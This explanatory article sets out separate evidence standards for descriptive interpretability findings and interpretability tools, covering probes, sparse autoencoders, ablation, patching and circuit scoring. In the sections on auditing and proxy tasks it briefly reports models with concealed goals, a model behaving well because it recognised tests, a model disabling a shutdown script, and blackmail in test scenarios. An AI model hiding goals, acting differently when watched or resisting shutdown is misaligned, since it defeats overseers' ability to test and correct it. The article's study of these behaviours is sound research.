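# Separate evidence standards for interpretability findings and interpretability tools

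## What is the difference between describing a network and offering a tool?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers design a training process that adjusts these numbers until the network performs well on examples, but they mostly do not know why the resulting network works. Much recent interpretability research concerns language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text and underlie chatbots such as Claude.

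Mechanistic interpretability looks for the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "or to accomplish other practical goals". This definition covers two rather different products, an explanation of how a network computes something and a method for a practical task, such as catching a false answer. Some researchers have proposed separate standards of evidence for the two.

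### Terms

While a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on. One layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, produces 2,304 activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so they speak of directions in the activations.

A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that researchers take to represent one concept. Anthropic extracted millions of features from one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including features for San Francisco, lithium and the chemist Rosalind Franklin.

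Features do not come with labels, and many researchers think that a network represents more of them than it has dimensions. A common way to look for them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

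where each d is a learned direction, each z is the strength of that direction on the present input, and nearly all the z's are zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 directions, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. The training rewards accurate and sparse rewriting. It does not directly reward finding the directions that the network itself uses.

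A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 such properties in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* One property was whether a newspaper headline had run on the front page.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to the researchers who identify it, performs a particular computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a short one. When a user asks Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for "Dallas is in Texas" become active and connect to features for "the capital of Texas is Austin".

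Researchers also change activations to see how the output changes. Ablation means removing or neutralising a component. When Anthropic subtracted the "rabbit" pattern while Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the line ended in "habit" instead of "rabbit". Activation patching means replacing activations from one input with those from another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of France is" and inserts activations from "the capital of Italy is". If inserting a component's activations moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. The method does not detect components that carry only the fact that the answer is a city, because both prompts share that fact.

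Steering is changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, usually by adding a multiple of some direction d:

new x = x + αd

where α sets the strength. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, added a direction associated with unfamiliar names and got Gemma 2 2B to decline a question about a well-known basketball player. The same operation can serve as an experiment on the network or as a product for controlling it.

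Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation a network performs. Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. When a user asks how it reached 95, it describes carrying the one. That explanation is unfaithful, even though carrying the one also gives 95. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same intermediate steps. Research on circuits often uses "faithfulness" for the weaker, behavioural kind.

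Auditing is investigating a model to find hidden or unwanted behaviour. Anthropic studied a variant of Claude trained to have a concealed goal, and its researchers found features related to that goal even though the model did not readily disclose it. Such an audit can serve as a proxy task, which is an objective task on today's models that measures progress towards an aim nobody can yet test directly. Because the researchers planted the goal, they can check whether an auditor has found it, but they would have no known answer to check against if a goal arose by accident in a future model.

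### The two claims, and an invented example

A descriptive claim is about what a network represents or how it computes something. Its truth does not depend on whether anyone benefits from knowing it. A tool claim is that a method helps someone do a task such as detecting, steering or auditing. Whether that is true depends on the task, the person, and what else that person could have used.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction between explaining neural networks as objects of scientific interest and explaining a network's results for an application such as medical diagnosis. This does not quite match the distinction between describing a network and offering a tool. An account of why a network classified one X-ray as it did is still a description, and someone makes a tool claim only by adding that the account helps a radiologist.

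In an invented example, a team of researchers asks a language model questions about thousands of named people, some famous, some obscure and some fictitious. They count a person as recognised if the model gets at least two facts about them right, and as unrecognised if it gets every fact wrong. They record the activations at the last token of each name and find a direction along which readings are high for recognised people and low for unrecognised ones. The researchers report that this direction encodes whether the model recognises a named person. They also say that it can flag made-up answers, with software that warns the user whenever the model answers a question about somebody and the reading is low.

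The claim that the direction encodes recognition is descriptive, while the claim that it can flag made-up answers is a tool claim. A paper that makes at least one claim of each kind is a mixed paper. The invented paper is mixed, and similar real papers exist. Its rule for sorting people into recognised and unrecognised comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who reported directions in Gemma 2 that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar players, films, cities and songs. They then searched separately for a direction that predicts wrong answers, looking at the end of the question instead of at the name. The separate search was sensible because a model can recognise a name and still get the answer wrong.

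### Four combinations of truth and usefulness

Suppose the direction encodes recognition and the model tends to guess when it does not know a person. Most of its made-up answers will then be about people it does not recognise, and a low reading will flag them. If the user has no easier way to find them, the description is true and the tool is useful. The description also explains why the tool works, which is some reason to expect it to keep working with new names.

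In a slightly different model, the same description can be true and the tool useless. According to Anthropic, Claude declines to answer by default, and a feature for "known entities" switches that default off. The model declines a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, and answers one about the basketball player Michael Jordan. If a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the feature may become active anyway, and the model then invents an answer. Because the direction encodes recognition, as the researchers said, a warning triggered by a low reading would miss exactly those answers, and for people with a low reading the model would mostly have declined already.

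A true description can also lead to a useless tool for more ordinary reasons. Asking the model "are you sure you know this person?" might catch as many made-up answers as the tool does, with less effort. Sharkey and colleagues see a similar risk for the whole field, in that researchers who study only a few convenient test networks may end up "merely making true statements" about them, with no immediate practical benefit.

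A false description can also accompany a useful tool. Suppose the direction tracks how rare the spelling of a name is and has nothing to do with recognition. Models tend to know less about people whose names seldom appear in text, so the warning would still catch a good share of the made-up answers. Probes are prone to this because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, they can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output. They add that this may be acceptable as long as the correlation holds on the data where people use the probe. Similarly, they say it may be hard to tell features that only recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it, but a monitor that flags both can still help catch the mechanisms.

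The false description leads to wrong predictions when conditions change. A developer who believes the direction encodes recognition will expect no warning for a celebrity with an unusual name and a clear warning for an unknown John Smith. If the direction tracks spelling, the developer will be wrong about both.

A false description and a useless warning are the easiest combination to produce by accident. For example, the team might have made its fictitious people with a name generator that favours certain endings, and the direction might pick up those endings. The description and the warning would then both fail on names from any other source. Such accidents are likely because the activation space is so large. With fewer than 2,304 names, a team working on one layer of Gemma 2 2B will almost always find some direction that separates two groups of names perfectly, however it assigns people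 to the groups.

Truth and usefulness both come in degrees, so real cases will be less tidy than these combinations, but they still show that evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other. If the researchers add the recognition direction to the activations and the model starts answering questions it used to decline, they have learned something about the network, but not whether the warning is better than asking the model. Nor would catching nine in ten made-up answers with the warning show that the direction represents recognition, because a direction for rare spellings might catch as many.

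Practical success can still count as evidence for a description. Sharkey and colleagues list engineering uses among the ways to test a hypothesis about a network, and Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if sparse autoencoders improve our understanding of networks, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. But to use a tool's success as evidence, someone has to show that the tool would probably have failed if the description were false. In the spelling case, the tool would have worked even if the description were false.

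### Two comparisons that share the name "baseline"

Researchers often use the word "baseline" for two different comparisons. Testing a description of a network requires a control, which shows what result would appear if the description were false. Testing a tool requires a task baseline, which is a simpler or standard way of doing the same task, such as prompting (asking the model in ordinary words), fine-tuning (training it further on chosen examples) or a linear probe.

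*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a well-known control experiment from 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of its brain as predictive of emotion. Because a dead salmon has no emotions to detect, the analysis had to be at fault. The equivalent control for a trained neural network is to repeat the interpretability analysis on a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the analysis finds a "recognition direction" there too, finding one in the trained network is poor evidence of recognition.

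*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a control for probes, in which they are trained to predict random labels. The network's activations cannot encode arbitrary labels, so any success must come from the probe's own learning. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe predicts recognition with 90% accuracy and random labels with 85%, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 90% is much weaker evidence that the activations encode recognition.

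*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey, describes these control tasks as "a baseline for probe performance".

The wording in that 2026 survey is ordinary usage, and other papers also call their controls "baselines." Korznikov and colleagues use the word for autoencoders in which they froze some parts at random values, to test whether the usual scores distinguish learned features from random ones. Ferrando and colleagues use it for steering with a random vector.

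Kantamneni and colleagues use the word "baseline" differently. Theirs are task baselines, standard methods such as logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classification that a practitioner could apply directly to the activations. They compare a practitioner who has only those methods with one who can also use probes built on sparse autoencoders. Each practitioner chooses the method that does best on validation data and then tests it on fresh data. The comparison shows what the sparse autoencoder probes add to the standard methods.

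For the recognition example, suitable controls would be a copy of the model with random weights, a random relabelling of the names, or steering along a random direction of the same length. Suitable task baselines would be asking the model whether it knows the person, or training a linear probe directly on right and wrong answers. Beating a random direction gives users no reason to adopt the flag, since they would never have relied on a random direction. If the flag did worse than simply asking the model, that would be evidence against using the flag but not against the description, because the model's answer might itself depend on the recognition direction. Ferrando and colleagues found some sign of this in Gemma 2, where steering along their recognition directions shifted the model's yes-or-no answers when they asked whether it was sure it knew a given name.

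## Who has proposed different standards for the two kinds of claim?

The full rule would require researchers to support descriptions with causal tests and successful predictions, and to support tools by showing that they outperform simpler methods. None of the best-known proposals for judging interpretability research contains the whole rule. The oldest part of the rule is the general idea that the evidence should suit the claim.

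### Matching the evaluation to the claim

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) predates large language models, and many of its examples concern systems that help people make decisions in medicine or lending. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that researchers were judging interpretability by intuition. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models, such as short lists of rules, to be interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Researchers in the rest of machine learning already did better by matching their evidence to the kind of claim they made. Someone who builds a game-playing program shows that it beats a human player, while someone who proposes a general learning method shows that it works across many standard benchmarks.

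For interpretability they proposed three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real people and the real task. If a system explains its diagnoses to doctors, then doctors should diagnose patients with its help, and the researchers should measure whether they make fewer errors. An important comparison is how much explanations written by other people would have helped.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses real people and a simpler task, often with laypeople, who are cheaper to recruit than doctors. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict what the model will output for a given input. They might also say how an input would have to change for the output to change.
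- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. A formal property, such as how few variables a model uses, stands in for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters, though it may also suit immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

For the invented recognition direction, an application-grounded study would give the warning software to people who use the model for research and count the made-up answers they catch. A human-grounded study might show laypeople the direction's reading for a name and ask them to predict whether the model will get facts about that person right. A functionally-grounded study might only report that the explanation uses one direction instead of fifty.

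Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude that the type of evaluation should match the claim, just as a paper about reliability should report more than accuracy. However, their three levels of evaluation separate claims by how closely they concern a particular application, rather than separating descriptions from tools. They define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms, so all three levels measure how well an explanation serves people, or some stand-in for that. Predicting the model's output comes closest to testing a description, but it tests only behaviour, so someone who wrongly believes that Claude adds by carrying the one would pass. None of the levels requires researchers to intervene inside the model.

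Sharkey and colleagues, writing about network internals, set a more specific standard for tools. In their discussion of validation, they ask researchers to compare tools fairly with relevant baselines, on real tasks that are not cherry-picked. A comparison would be unfair if, for example, a team spent weeks tuning its own method and an afternoon on the baseline prompt. A team that tried twenty tasks and reported only the three where its tool won would be cherry-picking. But they also accept engineering uses as tests of a description, so they do not fully separate the standard for tools from the standard for descriptions.

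### Methodology and understanding

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, separates the two standards most clearly. In it, Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team explained why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, to turn out well for the world. The team now prefers problems that bear directly on that goal and that researchers can test on today's models.

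The team distinguishes methodology contributions, which give insight into how best to solve some type of problem, from understanding contributions, which give insight into a phenomenon. For methodology, the team calls comparison with baselines "crucial" and says the test tasks typically need to be relevant to safety. For understanding, researchers mostly have to derive non-trivial empirical predictions from their interpretation and show that those predictions hold up. This is very nearly the two-standard rule, with the extra condition that the interpretation must itself be relevant to safety.

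One of the team's worked examples illustrates the difference. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, wanted to know what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length before answering. They measured how much a reasoning model's predictions differed at each token from those of the base model, which had not had that training. The large differences were mostly at the starts of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to reconsider a step. When the researchers had the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. They therefore guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at selecting when to do so.

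If that was right, telling the base model when to backtrack should make it much better at solving problems. The researchers built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model occasionally steered it to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Google DeepMind comments that it matters little whether another way of comparing the two models would have worked better than measuring differences token by token, because the contribution here is understanding. Baselines are still important as controls that put the hybrid's performance in context. For example, if the base model did almost as well without help, or if backtracking at random moments helped just as much, the hybrid's success would be little evidence for the hypothesis. If the researchers had instead recommended their measure as the best way to find out what training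 changed, they would have needed to compare it with the alternatives.

The condition about safety differs in that it concerns a finding's importance rather than its truth. A correct account of how a tiny model adds numbers could make excellent predictions and still not meet it. The team reasons that findings about models very unlike future ones are seldom useful in themselves, and that such work mostly shows which methods are good for gaining understanding. The team therefore counts most of the field's safety-relevant contributions as methodology, including many that look like descriptions.

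The team's rule also applies to a study it supervised, by Ferrando and colleagues, of recognition in Gemma 2. The team cites the steering results as evidence that the model represents whether it recognises a name, and they are suitable evidence for a description like this. But the team also writes that the study mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unexpected things. By the team's own rule, this second claim needs a comparison with other ways of discovering unexpected things, which the steering experiment does not provide.

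### What a proxy task can be

The team wants both kinds of contribution to pass a proxy task. Each proxy task stands in for a "North Star", a goal that should be a meaningful step towards AGI going well.

Its main example is evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to notice that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for alignment, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model was much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector from one pair of contrasting prompts, one about being tested and the other about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that vector, the rate was about 8%. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a model that shows it today.

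According to Google DeepMind, success on a good proxy task would make researchers believe they had come closer to the North Star. A lie detector that only detects explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, might score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss any strategic deception. The team also says the Sonnet result may be confounded. If the vector contains concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. So even this practical result depends partly on a descriptive claim about what the vector represents.

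For an understanding contribution, the proxy task can simply be a prediction that an intervention will have a particular effect. For example, if a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model comply. The intervention can also be a change to the prompt. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. If so, a clearer instruction should solve the problem, and when the researchers told the model that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

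The team does not want these tests to rely only on interpretability's own concepts. If a sparse autoencoder feature has causal effects and seems, from the texts that activate it, to represent evaluation awareness, the team considers that fairly weak evidence. It would be better to show that steering with a vector made from prompts about evaluation increases blackmail in a test scenario. This standard is stricter than requiring a correct prediction of any kind. If someone correctly predicted how ablating one component changes the activations of another, the team would presumably still want to see an effect on the model's behavior.

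This preference comes partly from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. For months the team measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced activations at a given level of sparsity. The numbers improved, but the team could not tell what a given amount of error implied about what the autoencoders could do. It learned more by testing predictions about tasks. For example, it expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to generalize better to unfamiliar kinds of data, but found that they largely did not.

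In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the post, Nanda explains why the team wants both a task and a North Star. Objective tasks help researchers find true insights, since it is very easy to fool oneself without them. But a true insight may be useless, so the task should also track something that matters. This implies separate tests for truth and usefulness, though the team would like every project to pass both.

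"Task" here can mean anything from a yes-or-no prediction to a contest between methods. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, objects that calls for pragmatic research will stay ambiguous until someone formalises what a concrete task is. This ambiguity affects the team's most controversial sentence about standards, which says ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". If a correct prediction counts as a payoff, this is an ordinary standard for a description, but if a payoff means beating other methods at something practical, the separation between the two standards largely disappears for ambitious work. The team's broad use of "proxy task" elsewhere suggests the first reading but doesn't settle the question.

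### Focused and exploratory projects

The team also distinguishes focused from exploratory projects by how researchers decide what to do next, not by whether the projects produce methods or understanding. In a focused project, researchers choose a North Star and a proxy task near the start, then try to solve the task. In an exploratory project, they follow their curiosity in a promising setting and look for a proxy task afterwards to check whether they have found anything. The team recommends a time limit for exploration, aiming for two weeks in its own work, and advises researchers to move on if they cannot find a suitable task after a real effort.

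Google DeepMind calls the two distinctions orthogonal, and there are examples of all the combinations:

| | Methodology | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Focused** | Stopping a model from learning a misleading cue that is in all its training data, without changing the data | Finding out why Gemini disabled the shutdown script |
| **Exploratory** | Trawling through transcripts from a model's training for strange behaviour | Asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" persona is |

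The team gives debugging a safety issue as an example of one combination and trawling through data as an example of another. It does not classify the project on misleading cues, but that project began with a fixed problem and ended with a new method, which ablates unwanted concepts during fine-tuning. The study of the Assistant persona comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which Nanda's team considers unusually good at exploratory work on understanding. Lindsey's team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before it found a direction that seemed to represent the persona. It arrived at objective questions only after that, such as whether holding the direction at a high value makes a model harder to manipulate. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research.

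The type of contribution affects which test researchers need, and the type of project affects when they need it. These distinctions are independent, so researchers cannot excuse a missing baseline by calling a project exploratory. If they recommend a method they found while looking for something else, they still have to compare it with simpler methods. A carefully planned investigation of one phenomenon does not require a comparison of methods.

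### Actionability as a criterion for the whole field

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should give much more weight to what interpretability research enables people to do, alongside how well it explains models. They call work actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

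Actionability has two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, and validation is how much evidence shows that the action helps. If the team in the invented example wrote only that its direction "may help reduce hallucinations", its paper would be low on both. If the team specified the layer, the threshold and the wording of the warning but never tried them, the paper would be high on concreteness and low on validation. To score highly on both, the team would also have to show that the warning improves an outcome that matters to people outside interpretability.

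Orgad and colleagues think the field rewards the wrong things. Papers can get accepted for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Orgad and colleagues also complain that researchers grade interpretability methods "on a curve" by comparing them only with one another.

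Their remedy is a six-step checklist. With the recognition example filled in, it looks like this:

1. Define a specific problem that the research should eventually help solve (the model makes up facts about people).
2. Identify the audience (the developer who would install the warning, or the user who would see it).
3. Propose a concrete action (warn the user when the reading is below a certain threshold).
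4. Where possible, carry out the action and measure its effects.
5. Use realistic settings, including large models and data that is not synthetic (real people's names as well as fictitious ones).
6. Measure success by whether the work beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, generalises to other models and settings, avoids damaging unrelated abilities, and gives the intended audience useful explanations.

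Most of this is a standard for tools, but Orgad and colleagues also include tests that suit descriptions. For insights used to change a model's output, they ask for mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that intervening on the components named in an explanation should have the predicted effects and leave unrelated behaviour intact. For instance, researchers who claim to have found the part of a language model that compares items when it sorts a list should be able to intervene there and make the model swap two particular items. They also ask for specificity, so intervening on a neuron that supposedly controls whether a review is positive or negative should change the review's tone but not its factual content.

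Orgad and colleagues list these demanding causal tests alongside the comparison with prompting, as criteria for judging whether work is actionable. They do not say in the list that a description that passes the causal tests can count as successful even if prompting works better. They do separate truth from usefulness in one place, noting that an explanation for users may be faithful but too hard to understand.

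They also do not require all interpretability work to lead to action immediately, and they answer David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven research by calling actionability a yardstick. One of their examples is a 2021 account of certain layers in language models as a kind of memory, which recommended no specific action but later helped motivate methods for editing what models know. They call such exploratory work imperative. But their examples are studies that others have since built on, and a reviewer does not know whether anyone will build on a new paper. The exemption allows a new paper to be impractical, but gives the reviewer little help in deciding whether its description is well supported.

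Orgad and colleagues keep the criteria together because, they argue, practical applications are evidence that an insight reflects the model's real behaviour instead of an artefact of the analysis. This is sometimes right, but not in cases like the invented direction for rare spellings, where the warning works although the description is false.

### What the authors state and what has to be inferred

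Doshi-Velez and Kim state that the evaluation should match the claim. Sharkey and colleagues, Google DeepMind, and Orgad and colleagues all ask for baseline comparisons when someone proposes a method for practical use. Of these, only Google DeepMind explicitly asks for different evidence for methods and for understanding.

The requirement that a description pass causal tests is partly an inference. Google DeepMind gives the outcomes of interventions on activations as one example of a suitable prediction, alongside changes to the prompt and hand-made inputs designed to fool the model. Orgad and colleagues ask for interventions on components, but as part of their account of actionability. The requirement comes from applying their test of faithfulness to descriptions whether or not anyone acts on them.

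The claim that a description can meet its standard without practical benefit is also an inference. Nanda's distinction between true and useful insights supports it, but his team still wants understanding to be relevant to safety, and Orgad and colleagues want the field as a whole to become more useful. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the two standards cannot coexist because the one with a metric displaces the other.

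Applying the standards to each claim separately goes beyond what Google DeepMind proposes. The team asks what a project's key output is, which works well when there is only one. A mixed paper has at least two, and asking only about the main one could leave the other claim without the right evidence. "Methodology" also covers more than practical tools such as monitors, because it includes methods for gaining understanding. To fit the two-standard rule, a claim that sparse autoencoders are good at finding unexpected features has to count as a tool claim, with discovery as the task.

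| Proposal | Evidence for a descriptive claim | Evidence for a tool claim | Separate standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | No test of internal workings; people may try to predict the model's output from an explanation | Tests with people on the real task or a simpler version of it | Only the general principle |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Tests of the hypothesis, including engineering uses | Fair comparison with relevant baselines on real tasks, without cherry-picking | Partly |
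| Google DeepMind | Non-trivial predictions that hold up, about something relevant to safety | Comparison with baselines, typically on tasks relevant to safety | Yes, by type of contribution |
| Orgad and colleagues | Interventions with the predicted, specific effects; exploratory work need not be useful yet | Better results than prompting or fine-tuning, in realistic settings and without side effects | No, one main criterion with an exemption |

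## What causal evidence should a description of a network's workings have?

The researchers in the invented example have found that readings along their direction correlate with whether the model recognises a person. If this holds on thousands of new names, and random labels give nothing like it, then anyone with access to the activations can tell whether the model recognises a name. This would not show that the model uses that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel from neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of an object from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

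To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the information and see what happens to the output.

### Ablation

The simplest change is to remove the direction. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, then x·d is the reading along it, and the researchers replace the activations x with

new x = x − (x·d)d

Suppose the researchers ask the model about invented people, for whom "I don't know" is the right answer. The model gives that answer for 80% of the names. The rate falls to 20% when the researchers remove the direction, but only to 78% when they remove a random direction instead.

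The fall of 60 percentage points, compared with 2 for the random direction, is good evidence that the model's "I don't know" depends on something along this direction. Removing a random direction tests whether any change at this layer would have the same effect, but it is a rather weak control. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction carries on average only 1/2,304 of the squared length of the activations, so removing it hardly changes them. A fairer control would try many other directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along this one.

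The figures are compatible with several descriptions. The direction may represent whether the model recognises the name, or how rare the spelling is, if the model treats a rare spelling as a reason to decline. It may also represent a general readiness to decline, in which case removing it should make the model more willing to give dangerous instructions too. The ablation alone does not distinguish between these descriptions, but the team could test each one. The ablation also does not show that the direction is the whole mechanism, since the model still declines for 20% of the names. The team should also read the new answers, because "I don't know" would become rarer if the model had started producing nonsense. The ablation provides no evidence about the warning software.

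Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) and causal role (what the component does). In their example, a zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region, but soon recovers after a permanent lesion to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, which makes the region look more essential than it is. Ablating a component of a network can also make it look less essential than it is, because later components sometimes compensate for its removal.

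The value researchers substitute for the one they remove also matters. The formula above sets the reading to zero. If readings for all names normally lie between 5 and 15, zero is outside the range the model normally produces, and the model's behaviour may change for that reason alone. Mean ablation substitutes the average over some set of inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the value from another input chosen at random, which is at least a value that occurs in practice.

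### Activation patching

Activation patching takes replacement activations from a chosen input instead of a random one, and researchers can do it in two directions. They can insert activations from a question about a famous person into a question about an invented one. If the model then tries to answer, the inserted activations are sufficient, in that prompt, to make it try. Researchers can also insert activations from the question about the invented person into the question about the famous one. If the model then declines to answer, the original activations were necessary for it to try.

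Inserting activations and disrupting them can give different results. Suppose either of two components can trigger an attempt to answer. Inserting the "famous" activations into either one will trigger it, so both look important. Disrupting only one does nothing, because the other still works, so neither looks important. A researcher would need both experiments to learn that each component is sufficient but neither is necessary.

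A patch can also work through a route the network does not normally use. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a demonstration of this by Makelov and colleagues. Patching what seemed to be the correct direction for a known feature changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it in the same small subspace. The successful patch was therefore poor evidence that the behaviour depended on the feature's direction.

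### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to go from single components to a whole mechanism. The researchers studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on unfinished sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In one, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The researchers measured the margin by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56.

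Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small solves the task much as a person could, by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one left over. In their description, some attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, detect that "John" has occurred before. Other heads use this to make a third group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

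They found these groups by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They also tested individual heads. When they simulated a name mover attending perfectly to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The finished circuit has 26 heads, active at particular positions in the sentence, and makes up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

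To see whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all the ones they knew about. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which do not normally move names, had started doing so. They called these heads backup name movers and added them to the circuit. They had also learned that a circuit can perform well and still be a poor account of the network, so they proposed three criteria.

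One standard is faithfulness, which requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model. "Interpretability in the Wild" tested this by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with average values. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the whole model's 3.56, or 87% of it.

Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but a description of only one leaves out half the mechanism. To test for this, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model and compare the results. If the full model performs much better, the circuit is missing something the model uses. The gap should be small whichever part of the circuit they remove. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang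 and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. But when they searched for the worst subsets, adding one component at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference.

Minimality requires every component in the circuit to matter. A backup head may have little effect until the main heads are removed, so for each component the researchers look for a set of other components whose removal reveals its effect. Every component in the circuit passed by changing the score by at least 1% of its original value, though some barely did.

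Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, which was better than the fuller circuit's. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly in the search for worst cases.

The evidence supports the claim that these heads account for most of GPT-2 small's performance on sentences of this kind, but not that the circuit is everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues write that the circuit fails the hardest tests. Still, the account made a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. In sentences where "Mary" also occurs twice, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, against 0.4% in control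 sentences with an extra "John". Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. This would count against the circuit as a tool for finding them, but the prediction is still evidence for the description.

### Scoring a circuit

The 87% is a plain ratio of two scores. More recent work usually subtracts what the model scores when researchers have ablated everything:

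F = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula with mean ablation, averaging the scores over a dataset. In a made-up example, the circuit scores 3.4, the fully ablated model 0.4 and the full model 4.0. Then F = 3.0/3.6 = 0.83, so the circuit recovers 83% of the effect. A random circuit of the same size that scores 0.6 has F = 0.2/3.6, or about 0.06. A plain ratio would give the random circuit 0.6/4.0 = 0.15, mostly because the fully ablated model already scores 0.4.

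The random circuit is a control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit does better than all 100 of its random sets. This test is worth running, but even a carelessly chosen circuit will pass it, because a random set will usually lack something that the rest of the set depends on.

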